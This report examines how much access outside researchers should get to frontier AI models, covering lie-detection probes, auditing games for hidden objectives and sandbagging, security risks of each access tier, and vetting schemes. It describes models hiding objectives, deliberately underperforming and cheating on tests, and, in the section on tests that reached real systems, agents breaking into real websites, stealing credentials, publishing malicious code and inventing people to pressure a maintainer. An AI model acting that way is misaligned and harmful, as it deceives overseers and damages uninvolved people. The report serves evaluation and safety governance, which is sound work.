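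All these scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues then tested them on new kinds, in which a model denied knowing about a dangerous subject, deliberately chose a wrong multiple-choice answer or misdescribed its own character. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For Llama, it ranged from 0.81 on false self-descriptions to 0.49, no better than guessing, on wrong multiple-choice answers.

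More access or more data sometimes lowered the probes' scores. On the multiple-choice lies, Llama and Mistral probes did better with log-probabilities than with every hidden layer added. Increasing the data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts also lowered the average score on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028 for probes that used hidden layers. On Qwen's denials of knowledge, however, full access raised AUROC to 0.87, from 0.63 with text alone.

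One likely reason for the drop is that the hidden layers contain traces of the system prompt. Although the probe never receives the instruction to deceive, it may partly have learned to recognise a model following that instruction. The drop was smallest for Llama on the false self-descriptions, where system prompts could also tell the model to lie. If this explanation is right, the gain of 0.13 overstates what a hidden layer would add for someone looking for lies that nobody asked the model to tell.

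These experiments also use small classifiers and open models as stand-ins for closed frontier models, which may behave differently. The experiments are good evidence that the value of access varies with the task, but a developer shouldn't treat the individual figures as forecasts for its own model.

### Finding a hidden objective

An auditor often doesn't know in advance what to look for. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one team secretly gives a model a bad trait and other teams try to find it.

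Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an influential auditing game in 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how one team trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to hide this objective. Depending on their access, the investigating teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that did not find it had only API access.

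The losing team had neither the weights nor the training data, so its loss is weaker evidence for handing over the weights than it first appears. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the game doesn't show how the API team would have done with the same samples. A developer who is reluctant to open the model's internals could reasonably try sharing training data first.

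AuditBench compares individual tools on 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates each model and makes ten guesses about what is wrong with it. With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals, by having a second AI write many varied pieces of text for the target model to continue outside the usual chat format.

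Tools that used activations did less well. On the models easiest to audit, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made the agent slightly worse on models whose training had most strongly discouraged confessions. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The investigator was partly to blame. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the test answers into its code. An interpretability tool gave a useful clue by picking up features related to the format of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a better investigator might have got more from the same access. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that a newer kind of tool, which describes activations in words, has also given AI agents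 no clear gains. A developer should therefore ask applicants what they have already found with the tools they plan to use.

The comparison also shows how much a developer could improve the query tier. The most successful methods needed an interface that let a researcher write the start of the model's reply, generate the user's side of a conversation or drop the chat format. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) counts these methods as black-box, although standard interfaces may not support them.

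Implanted behaviours may be a poor guide to ones that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary considerably with how the experimenters trained the model, and that gains may not carry over to natural behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces inside a model. If so, real problems could be even harder to find with interpretability tools than AuditBench suggests.

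### What fine-tuning adds

The case for fine-tuning is stronger when researchers want to know how much a model could do in the wrong hands. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied models treated with developers' methods meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge. It compared two ways of testing whether the knowledge was gone, using only prompts or modifying the model itself.

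The best fine-tuning result matched or exceeded the best prompting result on 64 of 65 models, and it matched or exceeded the best result from the UK AI Security Institute's private set of prompt attacks on 60 of 65. An evaluator who can fine-tune therefore gets a more cautious estimate of what people might extract with prompts that nobody has thought of yet. That estimate can be too high for a closed model whose users cannot modify it. All 65 models came from the same open 8-billion-parameter model, so the result needs repeating on larger ones.

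Fine-tuning is less useful for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators were given five models, two of which would deliberately underperform on certain tests. They first had 160 person-hours to study the models using prompts, transcripts and activations. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models.

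They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This helped them identify the sandbagger they had missed, but they still got only two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

This matters little to an evaluator who only needs to know what the model can do, but one who wants to claim that a model is hiding its abilities needs other evidence. Taylor and colleagues also caution that it may be easier to get full performance from their models, which performed normally when given a secret password, than from a model that deliberately underperforms without having been trained to.

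Charnock and colleagues expect extra time and resources to reduce false alarms. The sandbagging game didn't test this, since the investigators had less time in the training phase than in the first phase. More time might have helped them clear the honest models.

### Choosing the shallowest tier that works

A developer deciding whether to open a deeper tier can work through three steps with the researchers who want it.

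1. **Name the research question.** It should be specific enough that both sides know what would count as an answer. "Is the model honest?" is too broad. "How often does the model falsely say that it has tested its code?" is a question a team can plan for.
2. **Find the shallowest tier that answers it.** The researchers should explain what they would measure at that tier and why a shallower one would miss it. They should ask for specific permissions, not for a whole level such as AL3.
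3. **Ask whether more data or time would do as well.** The developer could offer a larger query budget, several more weeks or samples of training data, and compare the cost and risk with those of the deeper tier.

Suppose a team wants access to a model's activations to study its false claims about testing code. Activations wouldn't help much in measuring how often the model makes these claims. The team can measure that with only queries and logs, by comparing what the model says with the commands it ran. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise.

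The team might instead want a detector for cases where no record exists. Activations from the model's hidden layers could help, but the team can first test this on an open model. It would train detectors with and without those activations, on datasets of several sizes, and test them on a kind of false claim excluded from training. If the activations helped only with the kinds of claims seen in training, the developer would have little reason to open its own model's hidden layers.

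If they also helped on the unfamiliar ones, the developer could expose one layer of the closed model through a remote interface and repeat the comparison there. It should add more layers only if the first isn't enough. The developer will need to redo the estimate for later models, since Brundage and colleagues expect access to internals to become more important as evaluators reach the limits of black-box testing.

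## Estimating the security risk of each tier

To estimate a tier's risk, a developer needs to ask what could go wrong, who could cause it and whether anyone could undo it. Four different things can go wrong when outsiders work on a model:

- A researcher, or someone using the researcher's account, misuses the model, for example to plan a cyberattack.
- Someone steals the model, or learns enough about its design to copy part of it.
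- Findings leak. A report on how to get past a model's safeguards is as useful to an attacker as to the people who fix them.
- A test goes wrong and causes harm that nobody intended.

RUSI lists state-backed groups, criminals, competitors and insiders as possible attackers. Any of them could get in by stealing a trusted researcher's login details. In 2025, thieves took access tokens from a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, then used the tokens to copy large amounts of customer data. The chatbot was a trusted application, so stricter rules about who could connect would not have stopped the thieves.

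A developer can nearly always withdraw access, often within minutes, but undoing the damage is harder. The developer can fix a weakness if it learns about the problem before attackers do, but it can't recall information that has left its servers. That information remains a risk unless it goes out of date.

### What each tier exposes

Ordinary queries to a released model add very little risk, because any customer can send the same ones. Bulk queries are the exception, because a competitor can use the answers for distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the answers of a stronger one. Paganini (2026) points out in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* that distillation is legitimate and widely used. However, American developers object to competitors using it on their models without permission.

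On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

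Anthropic had earlier accused three of the same companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That is about 670 exchanges per account, so a host that watches accounts one at a time could easily miss the campaign. A researcher who sends 50,000 prompts would collect about 0.3% as many answers. A rival that can open thousands of accounts therefore has little reason to pose as a researcher, unless the model is unreleased and its answers can't be bought. The developer can't take the answers back. However, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves.

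At the reduced-safeguards tier, the raw chain of thought would probably make better training material for a rival than the answers alone. Misuse is also easier. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who asks a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. The developer could close the evaluator's account but not undo the attack. Honest researchers also create a risk, because their notes accumulate dangerous answers and prompts that defeat the safeguards.

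Output probabilities can reveal facts about a model's architecture, such as the width of its layers, because the model calculates the probabilities from its last layer, and that layer's size leaves traces in the numbers. RUSI cites work by Nicholas Carlini and others that recovered part of a commercial language model through its public interface. The loss at this tier is mainly commercial, and it shrinks as the developer moves on to new designs. A cap on the number of probabilities per account would make this kind of extraction harder, but it would hardly affect tests like the one with the leaves and the water, which compare only a few words at a time.

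Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards by undoing the training that taught it to refuse. RUSI cites a study that did this to a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The creator of WormGPT, a chatbot for writing malware and phishing messages, claimed to have made it by fine-tuning a freely downloadable model on malware data. When the fine-tuning happens on a developer's servers, the developer can delete the altered copy, and no other customer ever uses it. The training examples are harder to contain, because if the developer also sells fine-tuning to the public, anyone who gets hold of the examples could try them there.

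Activations and gradients contain much more information than text. Charnock and colleagues warn that researchers who have them might reconstruct some, or possibly all, of a model's weights. Gradients also make it easier to find attacks on the safeguards. Capping downloads from a remote interface greatly reduces the risk of reconstruction but does much less to keep attacks from getting out, because an attack may be a short piece of text that fits under any practical cap.

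A researcher who receives the weights can do all of this without the developer's knowledge. The model is then only as secure as the researcher's own computers, and nobody can recall a stolen copy.

### An access–risk matrix

In May 2026, RUSI published a more detailed assessment, the Access–Risk Matrix, which covers outside evaluators' access to closed models. The rows are kinds of access and the columns are kinds of risk. A dash means the matrix has no rating.

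| | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals (read) | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals (write) | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
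| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Environment and scaffolding | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Reconstruction means learning enough about how the developer built a model to build a similar one. Manipulation means altering the model itself, for example by adding a backdoor, whereas a jailbreak gets past its safeguards without changing it. Weaponisation means using the model to cause real harm, and exposure means accidentally releasing sensitive information. The last two columns cover stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended.

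RUSI consulted 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and civil society, mainly through three online workshops between October and December 2025. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project. The ratings are based on published research, public incidents and the experts' judgement. RUSI describes them as indicative and acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. Companies disclose few incidents, so there was no good record of actual losses to check the ratings against.

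A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access. It doesn't measure how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do. Queries rate high for jailbreaks and read access rates high for theft, but a jailbreak that the developer can fix is a much smaller loss than a stolen model. Adding up the ratings in a row doesn't give the overall risk either. RUSI names queries and evaluation data as the least risky kinds of access overall, even though each has a high rating and configuration has none.

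A developer also needs to adjust the ratings to its own tiers. The "read" row combines activations with weights, so its high rating for theft overstates the risk of an interface that returns only activations. The "write" row's high rating for manipulation fits a researcher who can alter the model everyone uses, but it fits much less well when the researcher fine-tunes a separate copy.

The matrix has a more serious gap in the row for environment and scaffolding, which covers the tools and network connections a model can use. RUSI chose to focus on harm that people cause or make possible, and its column for accidents covers only leaks of information. The matrix therefore doesn't cover a model that attacks a stranger's website during a test.

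### Tests that reached real systems

This happened several times in 2026. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, was running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real web address. OpenAI reported on 4 August that one of its models had mistaken the real website for part of the simulation. The model broke in, apparently through a basic security flaw, and then found and used login details for the site.

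Anthropic had already found similar cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, all involving Irregular's environment, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. In four of the runs, the models broke into the same company, extracted login details and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the affected organisations hadn't noticed them.

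Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives some reasons why nobody caught the incidents sooner. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Monitoring software is also less reliable in tests of hacking, because even the actions the model is supposed to take look like attacks. And evaluations typically had to be finished in 48 to 72 hours.

Cutting off internet access would have prevented these incidents, but it also makes some tests less realistic, since real attackers use the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left access on for a test of seven models in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 actions outside the scope of the exercise, in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was tested in 43 runs overall. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code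 to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

The tenth run used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and briefly made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. AISI has found no harm from any of the 19 actions. It had no system designed to monitor the test in real time, and discovered the actions because its security team noticed unusual network traffic.

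None of these tests needed fine-tuning or access to a model's internals, only tools, a network connection and fewer safeguards than usual. Depth of access is therefore a poor guide to the risk of accidents, and developers should require separate approval for internet access at every tier. The people harmed may have no connection to the test, so an agreement between the developer and the researcher doesn't protect them.

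In August, OpenAI promised a review covering requests for internet access and lowered safeguards, and rules for isolating, monitoring and stopping tests, but it didn't announce any finished changes. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported stronger containment, including offline environments, but this was for the company's internal training and testing.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them with new requirements. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testers to do the following:

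1. Run tests without internet access by default, and check the configuration before each evaluation.
2. Let the model try to escape from the test environment first, under close human supervision.
3. Confirm that the task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for ways around it.
4. State in the prompt what the model may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" is an instruction, whereas "You do not have internet access" is a claim that may turn out to be false.
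5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is introducing live monitoring. Irregular has cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to a source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

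### What the safeguards cost

Every safeguard makes some research harder. RUSI's first recommendation is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation, so a developer should know what each safeguard is for before requiring it.

| Safeguard | Risk it reduces | Research it hinders | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interface without weights | Theft of the model | Methods that the interface doesn't support | Building the service and running the model |
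| On-site work | Theft, leaked documents | Long projects, distant teams, work with the researcher's own tools | Travel, secure rooms, staff to supervise |
| Secure enclaves | Theft of the model or of the evaluator's tests | Very large computations | Specialist hardware and staff |
| Least privilege (only the access a task needs) | Misuse, theft and leaks, by limiting what one account can reach | Exploratory work and unexpected leads | Review of each request |
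| Logging | Misuse, distillation and accidents, if someone acts on the logs | Tests that the developer must not see | Storage, reviewers, false alarms |
| Time limits | Stolen or forgotten accounts | Slow studies and later replication | Renewals, some of them urgent |
| Contracts | Leaked findings, careless handling of data | Prompt or critical publication | Legal work and delay |
| Sealed test environment | Accidents | Realistic tests of online attacks | Checks before every evaluation |

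A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's operator. In principle, a researcher could use one to test a model without seeing the model or revealing the test to the model's developer. Charnock and colleagues consider enclaves promising but think they first need to handle large computations more efficiently. Current enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time.

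A developer that logs every query also collects the evaluator's test questions, and a model later trained on them could pass the test without being any safer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position: Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems*, argue that both sides need privacy. To provide it, an independent party could hold the full logs while the developer sees only query volumes and security alerts. The independent party would have to read the logs promptly, because reading them only after a test would be too late to stop an accident.

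Contracts are the main protection against leaked findings, because researchers necessarily know the weaknesses they report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI asked outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This is reasonable for a working jailbreak, but it could also delay an embarrassing result that helps no attacker. A fixed deadline, after which the researcher may publish, would limit the delay. RUSI also suggests non-compete clauses, which could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators because they work for several developers.

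### Is grey-box access safe enough?

Charnock and colleagues argue that AL2, their grey-box level, can be offered now because it is "unlikely to pose significant security risks" and existing safeguards could probably handle the remaining risks. These safeguards include remote interfaces, secure enclaves, confidentiality agreements and the separation of duties. Earlier in the paper, however, they say grey-box access brings "more significant security risks" than queries alone. AL2's exclusion of activations may partly explain the difference between the two assessments.

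Their conclusion about theft holds up fairly well. The weights stay with the developer, and companies have offered both fine-tuning and log-probabilities before. The main secret at risk is the model's architecture, which is valuable to competitors but wouldn't give them the model itself. RUSI classes fine-tuning as write access, which it rates the riskiest kind of access, but hosting a separate copy removes much of the danger of manipulation.

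I am less confident about leaked findings. AL2 lets a researcher remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning and see how its filters respond to each prompt. This access is close to ideal for learning how to defeat both, and a confidentiality agreement doesn't stop someone from stealing the findings from the researcher's laptop.

The argument fails for accidents. The models tested by Irregular and AISI reached real systems using permissions already included in AL1, the level below. Neither keeping the weights on a developer's servers nor signing a confidentiality agreement closes a tester's internet connection. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, before these incidents, and didn't test their safeguards in practice. AL2 is still a reasonable offer for many projects, but the developer also has to control what the model can reach while researchers work with it.

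For a highly capable model, the six tiers compare roughly as follows.

| Tier | Worst plausible loss | Reversibility | Main safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | A rival trains on the answers | The developer can close accounts but not recall answers | Volume limits and monitoring across accounts |
| Reduced safeguards | A user, or the model itself, attacks real systems | The developer can stop the run, but victims may suffer lasting harm | Sealed environment with live monitoring |
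| Probabilities | A rival learns details of the architecture | Permanent, but less valuable as designs change | Cap on the probabilities returned |
| Fine-tuning | Someone uses a version without safeguards to cause serious harm, or leaks the training examples | The developer can delete the copy but not its outputs or the examples | Hosted copy, with logs and controls on the data |
| Internals | Someone reconstructs much of the model or finds powerful attacks on it | The developer may be able to block the attacks but can't recover the model | Remote interface with limits on operations and downloads |
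| Weights | The complete model spreads without safeguards | Irreversible | On-site or enclave access instead of a copy |

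## Choosing who enters each tier, and in what order

A developer that waits for evidence of safety before opening a deeper tier faces a circular problem, because much of that evidence has to come from people who already have deeper access. For instance, before letting outsiders fine-tune a model, the developer would like to know how the model behaves after fine-tuning.

The developer's own staff already have full access, so they can provide some of the safety evidence needed before outsiders are given deeper access. Their tests are a sensible start, but outsiders can't check them, and the developer has a commercial interest in reassuring results.

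The usual way out is to let a few trusted evaluators in first:

1. The developer picks a handful of groups with relevant experience and good security, such as a government institute or a specialist like METR, and gives them deep access under tight controls.
2. These groups report what they found in the model and how well the controls worked.
3. The developer uses both reports to decide how deep a wider group may go, and with which safeguards.

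Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, similarly suggest letting a group use the model for a sustained period when the evidence is unclear. The group would work through a secure, closely monitored interface, and the developer would learn from how they used the model.

The first group's findings are better evidence about the model than about the people who come next. If five experienced teams fine-tune a model without incident, the developer has learned little about whether fifty university laboratories will keep their login details safe. The developer can limit this problem by changing one thing at a time, either giving a new group access that an earlier group has already tried or giving the earlier group deeper access. If it does both at once and something goes wrong, it will struggle to tell whether the new group or the deeper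 access was the cause.

### When the early findings are bad

The strongest objection to staged access is that if access widens only after good safety results, the models that most need study get the fewest researchers. If the first evaluators find that a model often deceives its testers, for example, access to it stays restricted, while a harmless model is opened to everyone. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) adds that if current models are fairly safe and later ones are not, the present could be a critical period for safety research, which researchers can't get back.

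When a model is riskier, the developer should tighten security and admit fewer teams before it reduces the depth of access. For a worrying model, it might admit five teams instead of fifty and have them work on its premises instead of remotely. Each team would still get access to activations or fine-tuning if its project needed them. Charnock and colleagues also propose access levels that get deeper as models get riskier.

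A drawback of this reply is that five teams have fewer ideas than fifty and may share the same blind spots. It also depends on the extra security working, and the tests that reached real websites in 2026 give some reason to doubt that it does. If a test environment leaks, the developer should stop the test and fix the environment before admitting anyone else.

The reply also doesn't extend to handing over the weights, because the developer's security can't protect a copy that has left its machines.

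### A matrix of groups and permissions

Kembery and Reed wanted developers to settle these questions before they had to decide about a particular model or applicant. They found that companies often made access decisions ad hoc. For example, OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for who counted as trusted.

Under one proposal, each company would publish a Responsible Access Policy. The company would commit to opening a kind of access only when it has a clear safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that doing so is safe enough. It would also test the model's capabilities separately under each kind of access, assess the skills and resources of each group of users, and name the people accountable for the decision.

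The results go into an Access Assessment Matrix, which pairs kinds of access with groups of people instead of the kinds of harm used in RUSI's matrix. Each cell gets one of three ratings: the evidence strongly suggests that access would be safe and highly beneficial, the evidence suggests that the risks could outweigh the benefits, or more research is needed. Kembery and Reed filled in their version only with hypothetical values.

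Here is an invented example. A developer has trained a model that is good at finding flaws in software. With its filters on, the model completes 2 of 40 hacking tasks, about the same as models already on the market. After a little fine-tuning, it completes 30. The developer might fill in the matrix like this:

| | Chat interface | Sampling API | Fine-tuning API | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
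| Governments and safety institutes | Open | Open | Open | Research further |
| Trusted auditors and partners | Open | Open | Open | Withhold |
| Research community | Open | Open | Research further | Withhold |
| Public | Open | Research further | Withhold | Withhold |

The chat interface is open to everyone because the filters work and the model adds little to what people can already do. Before opening the sampling API to the public, the developer wants to know whether the filters still work when people can send thousands of automated requests.

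The jump from 2 tasks to 30 in the fine-tuning column rules out letting the public fine-tune the model. But it is also a strong reason to give safety institutes and auditors that access, because someone outside the company should find out how much higher the score can go.

For the research community, the decision depends on whether the fine-tuning service can reject training data about hacking without also rejecting data for legitimate safety research. The auditors already have access, so they can test this by submitting harmful examples disguised in various ways, along with harmless ones that look suspicious. If the service handles nearly all of them correctly, the developer can open a trial to ten research groups. If it doesn't, those groups can still work under supervision while the developer improves the service.

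The matrix has no column for internals, so a developer would need to add one. The developer should also write into each cell the safeguards its rating depends on, because fine-tuning in a sealed environment and fine-tuning from a home laptop carry very different risks. The "research community" row includes both national laboratories and lone students, so the developer also needs a way to assess individual applicants.

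### Checking individual applicants

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) is the most detailed public scheme for choosing who enters each tier. It covers AI tools trained on biological data to make predictions or designs, such as the structure of a new protein. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. They based it on six case studies, interviews with 15 more people and a workshop.

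The scheme gives each tool one of four risk levels. Users must meet stricter requirements for riskier tools, and even stricter ones if they want the full model instead of an API.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use an API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
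| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

To choose a level, the developer first considers how someone could misuse the tool, for example to design a more harmful toxin. The developer can then raise the level for new experimental data, designs very different from anything in nature, or the ability to work across many kinds of organism.

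The checks on users build on each other:

- **Identifiable and legitimate:** The developer checks an email address or phone number automatically, then confirms that the person belongs to a relevant institution or group.
- **With a reason:** The developer confirms the person's identity more carefully, perhaps by video call or official identification. It also looks for a link to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks.
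- **With a specific project:** The developer checks the project plans, for example through grant documents or a colleague who knows about the work.

Companies that sell synthetic DNA run similar checks on their customers. When an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, they often go further than NTI's strictest level by asking for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer.

The API column is the most useful part of the scheme for other developers. At levels 2 to 4, the checks are one step looser for API access than for access to the full model, because the host can monitor use and keep its safeguards in place. A developer that keeps control of the model can therefore admit more people without rating the model as less dangerous.

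The risk levels are harder to transfer. They suit a tool with one main purpose, but a general-purpose model can write a poem or help plan a cyberattack. A developer that gave such a model a single rating would probably have to rate it high-risk and vet everybody. It makes more sense to rate each set of permissions, as Kembery and Reed do.

NTI's checks establish who the users are and why they want the tool, but not whether they can protect it. An honest professor with a poorly secured computer would pass all of them. Before giving access to internals or weights, a developer needs to check the applicant's security as well.

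### What the Code of Practice requires

In the EU, developers do not have full control over who gets access. Companies that sign the Code of Practice take on two sets of access duties, one before a model's release and one after. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. Appendix 3.4 describes the resources that evaluation teams should have, and Appendix 3.5 extends them to independent outsiders. Measure 3.5, which is separate from Appendix 3.5, covers monitoring after release.

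| | Before release (Appendices 3.4 and 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators | Qualified outsiders with suitable security | An "adequate number" of outsiders, chosen under published criteria |
| Model versions | Includes the version with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate | The most capable version on the market, and its counterpart with the fewest safeguards |
| Beyond ordinary answers | Activations, gradients, logits and chain of thought, as appropriate | Chain of thought, if available |
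| Time and cost | At least 20 business days for most evaluations, with an adequate computing budget | Free access, with no stated minimum time |
| Exceptions | The model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator | The model is similar to or safer than one already assessed |

The pre-release duty names the deeper kinds of access, including activations and gradients, but the words "as appropriate" make them closer to options than requirements. A developer could argue that queries were enough for a particular evaluation, and the text gives an evaluator no simple way to prove otherwise.

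The post-release duty requires shallower access, but it makes applying clearer for outsiders because the developer must publish its criteria for assessing applications. The duty specifically includes a helpful-only version of the model if one exists. It doesn't mention activations or fine-tuning, so an interpretability researcher has no obvious claim to either.

Measure 3.5 also lets the number of evaluators, the selection criteria and the security measures differ between model versions. A developer could admit fifty groups to the public version and five, under tighter security, to the riskier helpful-only version, so that both stay open to study.

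Companies choose whether to sign the Code, and its access duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed this would mean about 5 to 15 companies.

### How long the first evaluators get

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures up to April 2026 on how long outside evaluators had before a model's release. These are some of the clearest:

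| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
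| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These evaluations commonly lasted a week in 2025, although METR had two or three weeks for some OpenAI models. None lasted 20 business days (four weeks). METR came closest with GPT-5, which it first received four weeks before release and spent three weeks evaluating.

The two figures from 2026 show no sign of improvement. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, decided not to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken too long. These figures may not represent the whole industry, since many developers don't publish how long their evaluators had. miclchen compiled them with an AI model and spot-checked the results.

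Short testing windows weaken the usual solution to this circular problem. If the first entrants' findings determine how deep everyone else's access goes, the decision may depend on a few days' work done under a launch deadline. Developers could rely less on that work by keeping the same evaluators on after release, when nobody is waiting for them to finish. OpenAI's pilots of embedded assessments in late 2026 are another attempt to let a few evaluators examine a model more closely.

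### One model, two doors

Anthropic vets applicants to decide who gets a model with fewer safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it. Organisations working on beneficial applications in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

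On the six-tier scale, an approved organisation moves from ordinary queries towards reduced safeguards. It pays the same price per token as a Fable user. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

Many scientists lose very little by using Fable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks and Fable scored 74.6%, and the gap comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. This favors the two-door design, because most people don't have to apply for anything. But an average can hide a large loss for a few, and a researcher whose whole project involves dangerous pathogens may find Fable useless.

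Anthropic has also widened access over time. It extended Project Glasswing, one of its earlier access programmes, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. It then offered Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and said it hoped to open the model up later.

These programmes choose people who want to use the model for security or medicine rather than study it. An alignment researcher who wants to know whether Mythos lies more often than Fable doesn't obviously fit either programme. A developer that copies this design should add a separate route for researchers who study the model itself.

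### Who chooses the entrants

In nearly all these arrangements, the developer decides who may examine its own product. It has good reasons to refuse some applicants, but it also has an incentive to prefer evaluators who are quick, discreet and unlikely to embarrass it. Evaluators know this, and those who hope to be invited back may soften their reports without being asked. A rejected critic usually can't tell whether the developer refused for security reasons or to avoid bad publicity.

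Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. An institutional email address, a publication record and a large grant are easier to get at a rich university. Their interviewees recommended flexible criteria, free or cheap access, and having a person judge unusual cases instead of automatic checks. One interviewee pointed out that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

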